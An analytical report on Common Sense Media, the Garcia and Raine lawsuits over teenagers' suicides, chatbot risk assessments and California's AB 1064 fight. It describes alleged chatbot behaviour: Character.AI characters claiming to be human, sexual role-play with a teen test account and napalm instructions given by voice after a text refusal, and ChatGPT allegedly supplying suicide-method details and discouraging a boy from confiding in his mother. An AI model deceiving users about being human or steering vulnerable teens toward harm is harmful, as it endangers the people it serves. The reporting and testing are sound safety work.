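# Common Sense Media, Character.AI and the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides

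## What do the Garcia and Raine lawsuits allege, and how do they stand?

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit founded and led by James Steyer, rates media and technology for families and campaigns for child safety laws. It advises that nobody under 18 should use AI companion apps. In lobbying for laws on the subject, it has cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. The parents of both boys sued the companies whose chatbots their sons had used.

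A companion app is an AI chatbot product whose main purpose is to meet social needs such as friendship, romance or role-play. Sewell used one called Character.AI, where people talk with AI "characters" created mostly by other users. Adam used OpenAI's ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that helps with many tasks and that some people also turn to for company or emotional support. Both kinds of chatbot run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own, and a general-purpose chatbot can end up serving as a companion. The Raines allege that ChatGPT became one for their son. But a law that covers only companion apps would not automatically apply to ChatGPT, so the two cases do not support the same rule equally well.

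### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell died by suicide on February 28, 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Orlando that October. Her complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), names the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's ruling on the defendants' motions to dismiss, gives the fullest account of Garcia's allegations about her son, summarized from her amended complaint. According to the complaint, Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mainly with characters imitating figures from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Targaryen character.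 He spent more time alone in his room and quit the junior varsity basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. His parents took his phone away on February 23, 2024. Five days later he found it and wrote to the Daenerys character about coming home to her. The character urged him to do so, and he died soon afterwards.

Garcia alleges that the product's design made this possible. Characters stuttered, typed filler sounds and showed the moving dots that indicate someone is typing, and many insisted they were real people when users asked. Some had labels such as "Therapist". The app did not verify users' ages and gave them no way to report harmful content or filter out indecent material, yet until August 2024 it was rated suitable for children 12 and up. She also alleges that the company used children's conversations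 to train its models.

The complaint argues that Google contributed enough money, staff and technology to count as a co-creator of the app. The founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early chatbot model that Google declined to release on safety grounds. They left in November 2021 to start Character Technologies, and Google later supplied the startup with cloud computing. In August 2024, Google rehired both men in a $2.7 billion deal that included a license to the startup's model.

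Garcia's central claims are negligence and strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. She makes both claims about the product's design and about the failure to warn. She also sued for wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress, violation of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, and "negligence per se", which means negligence shown by the violation of a statute, here laws against the sexual exploitation of minors.

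The defendants raised mainly legal defenses. They argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive, and that product liability law did not apply to Character.AI because it was a service. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app.

### What the May 2025 order decided

Judge Anne Conway signed her order on May 20, 2025. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible claim, so the order contains no findings about what happened to Sewell.

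Conway held that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, much as earlier courts had let a beer vendor assert the rights of its customers. But it still had to show that those rights were at stake, and she found its argument thin. The defendants had compared the characters to figures in video games and to people on social media, both of which the Constitution protects. Conway said they had to explain *how* the output resembled those things, because courts protect speech for what it expresses. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a decision left to a language model is still a human being's expressive choice. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at this stage. This left the question open, and the defendants could have raised it again on a fuller record.

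Her ruling on product liability was more definite, but limited. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway followed a Florida decision about the Lyft ride-hailing app, which had separated a defect in the app from the information it carried. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. Missing age checks clearly fall on the product side. The human mannerisms are harder to classify, because Conway listed them among the design choices but they reach the user as words on a screen. A trial would have had to decide where to draw the line.

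Most of the other claims survived too. Conway found it plausible that Google was liable as a component manufacturer and for aiding and abetting, given the allegations that its own researchers had documented the dangers of the underlying model. She dismissed the emotional distress claim because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact and the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request. The founders remained defendants but could contest the court's jurisdiction over them again after 90 days.

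Some accounts overstated the ruling. One was headlined *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, calls the decision "truly historic" and says all four defendants had a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm, but Conway found only that Garcia had sufficiently alleged one. A news report carried by the Free Speech Center kept the qualifier "at this stage". Other accounts criticized the reasoning. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls the First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The critics have a point that the order settles little, since it depends more on the weakness of the defendants' briefs than on an analysis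 of chatbot output.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, across four states. They did not disclose the terms and admitted no liability. The agreement meant that no jury would weigh the app's part in Sewell's death against everything else in his life, and that the case would not take the speech question beyond Conway's ruling. It is unclear whether the parties have completed the settlement. Character.AI has since faced state lawsuits and a bankruptcy.

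### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26 of that year. Edelson PC (2026), one of the two legal teams representing them, describes the case as the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI. The defendants in the complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), are three OpenAI entities, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the family could not yet identify.

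According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and numbness, and in December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods from January 2025 and that it discouraged him from confiding in people close to him. After he had a hard conversation with his mother, it told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. In his last days it offered to help him write a note to his parents.

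The complaint supports this with counts from his chat history. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT. The family argues that OpenAI had this evidence and never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted text.

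The count of 1,275 mentions presumably includes messages urging Adam to get help as well as the ones his parents object to. The flags are more direct evidence of what OpenAI could have known, if its systems really did score the messages as Adam sent them. OpenAI's records could show whether they did.

Like Garcia, the Raines object to the product's design, including a memory feature that was on by default, human-like expressions of empathy, and a tendency to flatter and agree with users. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch a day before a Google event. They also cite figures that OpenAI published with a later model. GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions but 73.5% in tests that ran over several turns of conversation. These figures are some of the stronger material in the complaint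 because they come from OpenAI itself and fit the way Adam used the model, in long conversations over months.

The seven legal claims cover strict product liability and negligence (again for both design and failure to warn), unfair competition, wrongful death, and a "survival" claim for what Adam himself suffered. Under unfair competition the family invokes California's criminal ban on encouraging suicide and its licensing rules for psychotherapists. Besides damages, the parents want the court to order OpenAI to:

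- verify users' ages, and require parental consent and provide parental controls for minors;
- end conversations automatically when they turn to self-harm or suicide methods, and refuse questions about methods in a way users cannot get around;
- notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts;
- warn users about psychological dependency, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures;
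- submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

They also ask for the deletion of models and training data built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards.

OpenAI filed its answer on November 25, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company called the death a tragedy that "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that by his own account he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. The company also relied on its terms of use. PC Gamer quotes passages stating that users must follow policies that forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and attributing the harm to improper or unforeseeable use. The family's lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting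 Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act, and that the company had no explanation for the last hours of his life.

The two sides disagree less about the transcripts than this exchange suggests. The complaint says that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources and suggested reaching out, but objects that the conversation then continued. It also quotes Adam writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. The two sides still dispute causation. The family pleads that the product was "a substantial factor" in the death, which is a lower standard than being its only cause, so the earlier history helps OpenAI's case but doesn't settle it. The terms-of-use defense seems weaker than the causal one, because a teenager in distress is a foreseeable user.

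The case has moved slowly since. On February 3, 2026, Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with other suits against OpenAI, which puts them before one judge for the preliminary stages. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that there were 12 suits, to be paused until a trial judge took over. That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers on August 4, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no trial date and no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable. California has since passed a law named after Adam, and the litigation around the company has grown. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count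 eight suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week of October.

### Where the two cases meet and part

Both families say their teenage son confided in a chatbot for months without his parents knowing what it was writing to him. Both bring product liability claims that blame the chatbot's human-like design and a lack of warnings. The Tech Justice Law Project represents both families, which may explain some of the similarity.

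The two complaints allege different wrongs, however. Garcia's alleges that a role-play product drew a child into a sexualized relationship with a fictional character, and it names Google as a defendant for supplying technology to the product's maker. The Raines' complaint concerns an assistant that began as a homework aid. Its gravest charge is that ChatGPT gave dangerous information to a boy whom OpenAI's own systems had flagged. Their original complaint doesn't name any outside technology supplier as a defendant.

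Conway's order is of limited use to the Raines. It applies Florida law and does not bind a California court. Its distinction between an app's design and the ideas in it could even weaken part of their case, because so much of the harm they allege came through what ChatGPT wrote. Their claims about the memory feature, the rushed testing and the failure to end conversations are much easier to treat as claims about design.

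## Why does Common Sense Media say no one under 18 should use companion apps?

Common Sense Media argues that companion apps encourage emotional attachment and easily produce harmful material, and that adolescents are especially vulnerable to both because they are still developing. Its advice that no one under 18 should use the apps dates from April 30, 2025, when *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) announced its risk assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps. In these assessments, the organization tests an AI product, publishes the results and rates the risk as Minimal, Low, Moderate, High or Unacceptable. It rated companion apps Unacceptable for minors. Nina Vasan and Darja Djordjevic of Stanford's Brainstorm Lab for Mental Health Innovation advised on the work.

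### What the testers found on Character.AI

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* of Character.AI (2025) describes the tests behind the organization's verdict. Of the companion apps tested, only Character.AI allowed teenagers, and it had added protections for them after the first lawsuits. Testers used accounts modeled on people of various ages, including 14 and 17. They tried to draw out sexual misconduct and violence, manipulation and control within a "relationship", misinformation, verbal abuse and hate, and encouragement of drug use or self-harm.

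The most serious finding was that, for some testers, Character.AI's protections seemed to disappear when they switched from text to voice. In text, the app refused many sexual prompts from teen accounts. In voice mode, one character engaged in sexual role-play with an account modeled on a 14-year-old, even though the tester had stated that age. In another test, the text filter blocked a request for napalm instructions, but the character then gave them by voice.

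Testers also found that, on every test account, characters claimed several times to be real, to have feelings or to do things that humans do. This happened even though every chat had a notice under it that the user was talking to an AI, and characters often admitted it themselves. One character told a tester posing as a 14-year-old that it often dreamed about the user, and agreed that the two of them might be soulmates.

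Characters handled self-harm better, generally responding to obvious signs with a suicide hotline or another suitable reply. They did worse with indirect signs. After one tester described hearing voices and not eating, among other symptoms of mania, a character stopped expressing concern and became enthusiastic about a camping trip away from other people. Most characters at first steered talk of violence in a positive direction, and they disputed false claims about vaccines.

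Some of the examples are weak evidence about the protections for minors. The character that discussed mixing drugs was talking to an account modeled on a 21-year-old. Characters "almost universally" agreed to insult the tester, but only after being prompted for brutal honesty with swearing.

### How the findings became "Unacceptable"

Common Sense Media rates each product on eight principles that represent its values for AI. Character.AI's ratings were as follows.

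| Principle | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Keep kids and teens safe | Unacceptable | Sexual, violent and otherwise dangerous replies, some of them to teen accounts |
| Be effective | Unacceptable | Very good at forming bonds with users; disclaimers are easy to ignore |
| Support human connection | Unacceptable | Claims to be real; risk of dependence |
| Prioritize fairness | High | Racist jokes and stereotypes; white skin treated as the standard of beauty |
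| Be trustworthy | High | Users may trust a character that seems to care about them |
| Use data responsibly | High | Very personal conversations; a December 2024 error exposed some users' information |
| Be transparent and accountable | High | No transparency reports |
| Put people first | Moderate | Profits depend on pleasing users, but the app also offers free expression and some parental tools |

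The rating for effectiveness is odd because that principle covers whether a product works, and Common Sense Media's complaint is that Character.AI is "all too effective at hooking users". The same worry about attachment therefore counts against the app twice, under effectiveness and under human connection.

The overall rating is meant to combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, according to an older version of Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. The Character.AI report doesn't score the two separately, so readers cannot retrace the calculation, but the reasoning is clear enough from the text. Common Sense Media argues that following the characters' advice could be "life-altering or deadly" for teenagers, and it judges the harms likely because they were easy to reproduce in testing.

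The current version of *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes practice after the April 2025 rating. Under it, a "severe" harm leads to an Unacceptable rating even if it is only "infrequent", while a "significant" harm, one step lower, must be "probable" to lead to the same rating. If the organization reasoned in a similar way in April 2025, its rating is compatible with most teenagers using Character.AI without serious harm.

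### Why not keep the good uses?

The Character.AI report also lists possible benefits. Companions might ease loneliness or encourage creative writing. They might let teenagers raise subjects they are not ready to discuss with people they know, or help them think through friendships and peer pressure.

Common Sense Media says no one under 18 should use companion apps because "you can't separate the good from the bad." Users create characters for many purposes, and a character will follow a conversation onto almost any topic and into almost any kind of relationship. Whether that helps depends heavily on the user's mental health, and on how easily the user becomes attached to a companion or confuses the relationship with a human one. Common Sense Media thinks adolescence makes all of this riskier. It adds that Character.AI has a commercial reason to keep users coming back, and that users' ratings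 of replies push characters toward telling them what they like to hear.

This is a good argument against the open-ended chat that Character.AI offered at the time. It is less convincing against every possible companion, because a developer could limit a product to storytelling or social practice. Common Sense Media's own researchers seem to accept this. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) urges companies to support features such as creative brainstorming and conversation practice for social anxiety, within clear limits.

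In its Character.AI report, Common Sense Media criticizes two studies on loneliness that companion developers often cite. The first, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, includes a one-week test of long-term effects. Common Sense Media objects that a week is far too short, that the biggest improvement came on the first day, and that a control group without a companion followed a similar pattern. The last objection matters most because, if the control group improved about as much, the companion may have had little to do with the change.

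Common Sense Media counters that study with a four-week one by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialized less. But this result compares heavier users with lighter ones, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Common Sense Media also says that four weeks is too short to show whether companions relieve loneliness. By that standard, the four-week study is weak evidence that they make it worse.

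The second study surveyed students who had used Replika for more than a month and found more positive results. Its data come from late 2021, when Replika was not programmed to initiate intimate or therapeutic relationships. The version that Common Sense Media tested invited intimacy almost immediately, even when the user had asked for a friend, so there is reason to doubt that the older results still apply. But this difference also suggests that design matters a great deal, and that a companion that doesn't start romances might have quite different effects.

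None of these three studies followed teenagers through months of companion use. Common Sense Media acknowledges in its report that there is "not yet significant research" on whether excessive use leads to emotional dependence, and it calls for more work on long-term effects in its April recommendations. The under-18 advice is therefore a precaution based on product tests and on what is known about adolescent development.

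### How many teenagers use companions?

NORC at the University of Chicago began surveying 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media on the day the advice came out, and finished on May 14, 2025. The results could not have informed the advice, but the organization could use them to argue that the problem was widespread. Robb and Mann report that 72% of the teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one at least a few times a month. A third used companions for social interaction or relationships, which included conversation practice (18%) and emotional or mental health support (12%).

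The 72% figure depends on a broad definition of companions. The questionnaire described them as "digital friends or characters" for personal conversations, gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could also count. It told respondents to leave out homework helpers, but one of the activities it listed was chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". Someone who had once chatted casually with ChatGPT could reasonably have answered yes.

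Surveys by the Pew Research Center suggest that many of the teenagers Common Sense Media counted as companion users had only used general-purpose chatbots. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of US teenagers had ever used any AI chatbot, which is less than the 72% who told Common Sense Media they had used a companion. Pew found that 9% had used Character.AI and 59% had used ChatGPT. It asked about six products, which did not include Replika or Nomi, so the 9% is not an estimate for all companion apps. Pew also surveyed a few months later and worded its questions differently, but the gap is still hard to explain unless Common Sense Media's figure includes many teenagers who had never used a dedicated companion app.

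Sampling may also be a factor. Pew drew its respondents from a panel recruited mainly by random sampling of home addresses. Common Sense Media calls its survey nationally representative, but EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) reports that 719 respondents came from a panel recruited this way and 341 from one that was not.

The two organizations' findings are much closer on narrower questions. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same Pew survey that 12% of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice, which matches Common Sense Media's figure. That is still many teenagers, but far fewer than 72%. Some of Common Sense Media's later statements dropped this distinction. In written testimony to the Senate in September 2025, Robbie Torney, its senior director of AI programs,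 used the 72% as evidence that "these platforms are mainstream" (Torney, 2025).

Among teenagers in the survey who had used companions, 33% had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation, and 34% had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. But 80% spent more time with friends than with companions, and 39% had used social skills from these conversations in real life.

### Do the tests justify keeping all minors away?

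The April tests show what Character.AI could do, but not how often it did so with ordinary users. Testers were looking for failures, and Common Sense Media did not report how many times they tried or how often they succeeded. If a tester can claim to be 14 and still get sexual role-play, the company's protections for teenagers are seriously flawed, even if real teenagers rarely get the same result. But advice against all companion apps for everyone under 18 needs more evidence than that, because following it would also keep the apps from teenagers who would have used them harmlessly or benefited.

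There is a little evidence on how often chatbots expose children to unsuitable material. In March 2026 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots, 17% said that one had said or shown them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. In the same survey, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. The researchers say they cannot tell whether AI use causes loneliness, loneliness causes AI use, or something else causes both. The survey also counted search summaries and homework tools as AI, so the comparison is even less informative about companion apps.

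The Character.AI report also relies on the lawsuits. It states as fact that a companion "initiated abusive and sexual interactions" with a 14-year-old and encouraged him to take his own life. Garcia alleged this about her son Sewell, but no court had found it to be true. The report also presents allegations about a 17-year-old in another lawsuit as fact. These cases may well have been good reasons to test the app, but their strength as evidence of harm depends on the strength of the complaints.

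One alternative is to make the products safer and let teenagers keep using them. Scientific American, writing about Pew's figures, argued that adolescents will use AI anyway and that what matters is the design features, safeguards and age limits they meet. Common Sense Media is closer to this view than its slogan suggests. When it announced the assessments, Vasan said that "companies can build better" and that children should stay away until there were stronger safeguards. In July 2025 the organization wrote on its web page for the survey *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that the dangers of companions outweighed their potential "at least in their current form".

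The disagreement is largely about what should happen while companies make companions safer. Common Sense Media wants companies to show that a companion is safe before minors use it. Redesign without a ban means accepting some harm in the meantime and trusting companies to fix their products. The voice-mode failure is a good reason to distrust them, since it came after Character.AI had announced protections for teenagers. But a ban works only with reliable age checks, which raise privacy objections. On this evidence, the precaution seems sensible for parents deciding whether their child should use an app. A legal ban is harder to justify without knowing how common serious harm is.

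### From companion apps to ChatGPT

The April advice did not cover ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case. The Character.AI report distinguished companions from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and suggested that teenagers who wanted a nonjudgmental listener might run less risk with "a standard AI assistant". The Raines' complaint, filed about four months later, describes Adam using ChatGPT in much that way.

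Common Sense Media's view of ChatGPT became harsher. An undated report by FOX 29, *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*, mentions an earlier rating of "moderate risk" for teenagers. On October 23, 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) rated it High Risk. The organization called ChatGPT valuable for learning and creativity and credited OpenAI with better safety features, including parental controls. But it found that ChatGPT's protections weakened in long conversations and that alerts to parents about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours late. It advised teenagers against using ChatGPT for emotional support or mental health advice, but not against using it for homework.

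Common Sense Media's next assessment, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 14, 2025), extended this to Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Researchers and Brainstorm psychiatrists tested single prompts and long conversations in which symptoms of conditions such as depression, psychosis or an eating disorder emerged gradually. The chatbots had become much better at handling explicit mentions of suicide, but in longer exchanges they missed warning signs, strayed into side issues or offered general advice when they should have referred the user to a professional. Common Sense Media rated using chatbots for mental health support Unacceptable overall, and rated four of the eight principles Unacceptable and four High.

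This finding bears more directly on the Raine case than anything in the April reports. It also fits the OpenAI figures that the Raines cite, which show an older model doing much worse over several turns than on single questions. However, the assessment did not measure what happened to teenagers afterwards, and it overstates how many of them use AI for companionship or mental health support. Its claims that "three in four teens use AI for companionship" and that mental health support is one of teenagers' most common uses of AI both rest on the 72%, not on the 12% who used companions for emotional or mental health support.

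When Common Sense Media (2025) announced these results on November 20, it again made its advice conditional, saying that teenagers should avoid chatbots for mental health support "unless significant product modifications are made". In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media called separate, age-appropriate versions "the right direction" but reserved judgment on this one until it had tested it.

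Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT Unacceptable for everyone under 18 in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), after testing that ended on September 28. It called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off the product until it was safe. This time the organization published failure rates. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT supplied one for 77% of them before the launch and 74% after it. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the figure was 88% both times, below the 95% that Common Sense Media requires. The share of all 201 replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, but the share that urged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

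Testers also opened more than a dozen new teen accounts linked to a parent's account and used them to discuss suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation.

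These rates make the 2026 assessment of ChatGPT easier to check than the one of Character.AI, although they come from prompts that testers chose, not from a sample of real conversations. The two products also received the same rating for different failures. In April 2025, Character.AI produced sexual role-play for a supposed 14-year-old. In 2026, ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play and, in Common Sense Media's words, "did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm, eating disorders". It lost marks mainly because it did not reliably direct users to help and still talked like a friend.

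Common Sense Media warns against using its ChatGPT ratings to judge how the product changed, because it had made its tests more demanding. But its advice clearly changed. It appears to have kept its under-18 rule for companion apps, and it now also wants minors kept off ChatGPT, which it had recommended for learning a year earlier.

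## How did Common Sense Media use the two cases, and what did it win?

Common Sense Media cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine in press releases, an opinion article, Senate testimony and a letter to California lawmakers. Over the same period, it moved from asking for safeguards to asking for a ban. The bill it sponsored failed, and in September 2026 California instead passed Adam's Law, which lets minors use companion chatbots under certain conditions.

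### From safeguards to "no one under 18"

On October 23, 2024, as news of the Garcia suit broke, Common Sense Media (2024) published a statement by Steyer. He asked AI companies for ethical guidelines, mental health safeguards, age verification for teenage users and algorithms that put safety ahead of engagement. He told parents to monitor their children's chats and talk with them about the risks. He did not ask anyone to keep minors off the apps. The organization used the word "asserts" to introduce the suit, but Steyer then referred to "revelations about Character.ai's negligent practices", although Garcia still had to prove negligence.

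By April 30, 2025, Common Sense Media's position was that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. In *Why AI ‘Companions’ Are Not Kids’ Friends*, Steyer (2025) said that the organization had reached this position through its own testing. He also used the lawsuits as support, writing that the test results "should come as no surprise" given real-world examples. One was a 14-year-old in Florida who "died by suicide after falling for an AI companion". Steyer did not name Sewell or mention that this account came from a lawsuit. Most readers will take the sentence to mean that the companion caused the death, because it appears in a list of the risks companions pose to children, although it gives only the order of events.

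In the same article, Steyer distinguished companions from "better-known AI tools like ChatGPT and Claude", but his organization had blurred that distinction by September.

### What the cases were supposed to prove

On September 16, 2025, Torney testified at a Senate hearing where bereaved parents also spoke. His written testimony defined AI companions as including general-purpose chatbots "when they are used for mental health support or emotional support". Under this definition, Adam's death counted as a case involving an AI companion.

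Torney used Adam's case to show how far features that keep users engaged can go. He told the senators that ChatGPT kept discussing suicide with Adam "rather than trying to redirect the conversation", and that OpenAI had payment details for Adam's account but no system for contacting his family in a crisis. He presented both claims as fact, but the first goes further than the Raines' own complaint, which says that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources and then continued the conversation. Sewell's case appears only in a footnote, which cites a newspaper article for "real harm already documented".

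Torney asked for four things: age assurance, with limits on minors' access to companion products and emotional-support chats; liability for companies whose systems harm children; mandatory safety testing, with public reporting of failures; and a commitment that Congress would not interfere with state laws. If the allegations are true, Adam's case supports the requests for liability and testing fairly well. It provides little evidence about dedicated companion apps, because he didn't use one.

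The press releases for AB 1064 were blunter. On September 10, Common Sense Media (2025) said that at least two teenagers had died by suicide "related to their use of AI for companionship", without naming them. Twelve days later, Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) counted at least three and named Sewell, Adam and Juliana Peralta. Juliana, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023, and her family alleges in a lawsuit that Character.AI's characters manipulated her and encouraged her to isolate herself. The release said the three had died "after confiding in AI", which is more careful than "related to". But it used their deaths as evidence that AI companionship is unsafe for everyone under 18, and three deaths cannot establish how large the risk is.

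The most careful wording is in a letter from Common Sense Media and its allies. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, quotes the letter at length. They wrote that Adam "allegedly" became dependent on a chatbot and that Sewell was "allegedly groomed". But they concluded that the harms were "the direct result of design choices", which no court had found in either case.

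### AB 1064 and why Newsom vetoed it

Common Sense Media was the sponsor of AB 1064, which in California means the outside group that promotes a bill, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was its author. In April 2025 the bill covered companion chatbots and other AI products, and it required third-party audits. The state Senate later narrowed it to companion chatbots, defined as any system that simulates a sustained humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The legislature's analysts thought this definition included the version of ChatGPT that Adam had used.

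A company could not have offered such a chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of:

- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from getting help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child;
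- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety;
- putting engagement ahead of these protections.

The test was about what a chatbot could do, so a company that had taken every reasonable precaution might still have failed it. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued that general-purpose chatbots could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. It pointed out that ordinary weight-loss advice could encourage disordered eating in a child when the chatbot had no information about the child's illness. It also gave the example of a seven-year-old asking ChatGPT about Santa, where accuracy and kindness conflict.

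This objection was strong, even though the industry had an interest in making the bill sound unworkable. Language models respond unpredictably, and Common Sense Media's own tests had drawn harmful replies from one product after another. Anyone enforcing the law could have used those results to show that further failures were foreseeable. The organization nevertheless described the bill as keeping children away from chatbots "without guardrails in place", a standard that sounds much easier to meet.

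Governor Gavin Newsom also had a milder bill to consider, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. For users known to be minors, it also requires notices that they are talking to an AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and measures against sexually explicit content. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, reported that child safety advocates had first supported SB 243 but turned against it after amendments that they said gave too much to the tech industry. The amendments removed a third-party audit, among other provisions. Common Sense Media and another group, Tech Oversight, backed AB 1064 instead. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had opposed SB 243, came to support it.

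On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message he called the interactions AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent" but said its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely and can't if the state keeps it from them altogether. He promised to work on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

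In its reply, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" and said it would bring back a stronger bill. It did not answer Newsom's point about a total ban. Eight days after the veto, in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) recommended nearly the same list of harms to the US Senate. His version was stricter than the one Newsom had just rejected because it dropped the word "foreseeably", so a chatbot would fail if it was capable of any of the harms.

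### The deal with OpenAI

Common Sense Media also took the issue to California's voters, who can pass laws directly through ballot measures. OpenAI proposed a competing measure, and on January 9, 2026, the two merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called this "a surprising turn of events", since OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's bill the year before. OpenAI was also the defendant in the Raine case, which Common Sense Media had been citing for months.

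According to Common Sense Media (2026), the merged measure would have required AI companies to:

- use age assurance and turn on protective settings for minors;
- stop targeting advertising at children, and get parents' consent before selling or sharing minors' data;
- guard against content promoting self-harm, eating disorders, violence or sexual acts;
- prevent chatbots from fostering emotional dependence, simulating romance or passing as human;
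- give parents controls, and alert them to signs of self-harm;
- carry out yearly risk assessments and submit to independent audits.

The state's attorney general would have enforced the measure through investigations and financial penalties. The announcement didn't mention a right for families to sue.

Steyer defended the deal by arguing that two rival measures would confuse voters, while a joint one could bring in strong protections before AI repeated the damage done by social media. He said that Common Sense Media had written the measure and that OpenAI was supporting it. His argument has some merit, because an expensive campaign against OpenAI could have ended with no law at all. But the organization gave up a lot. It repeated in the announcement that companion chatbots "are not safe for anyone under 18", yet the terms it listed would have regulated minors' use of them. It also wrote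 that children had "taken their own lives after turning to AI for companionship", this time without naming Adam or anyone else.

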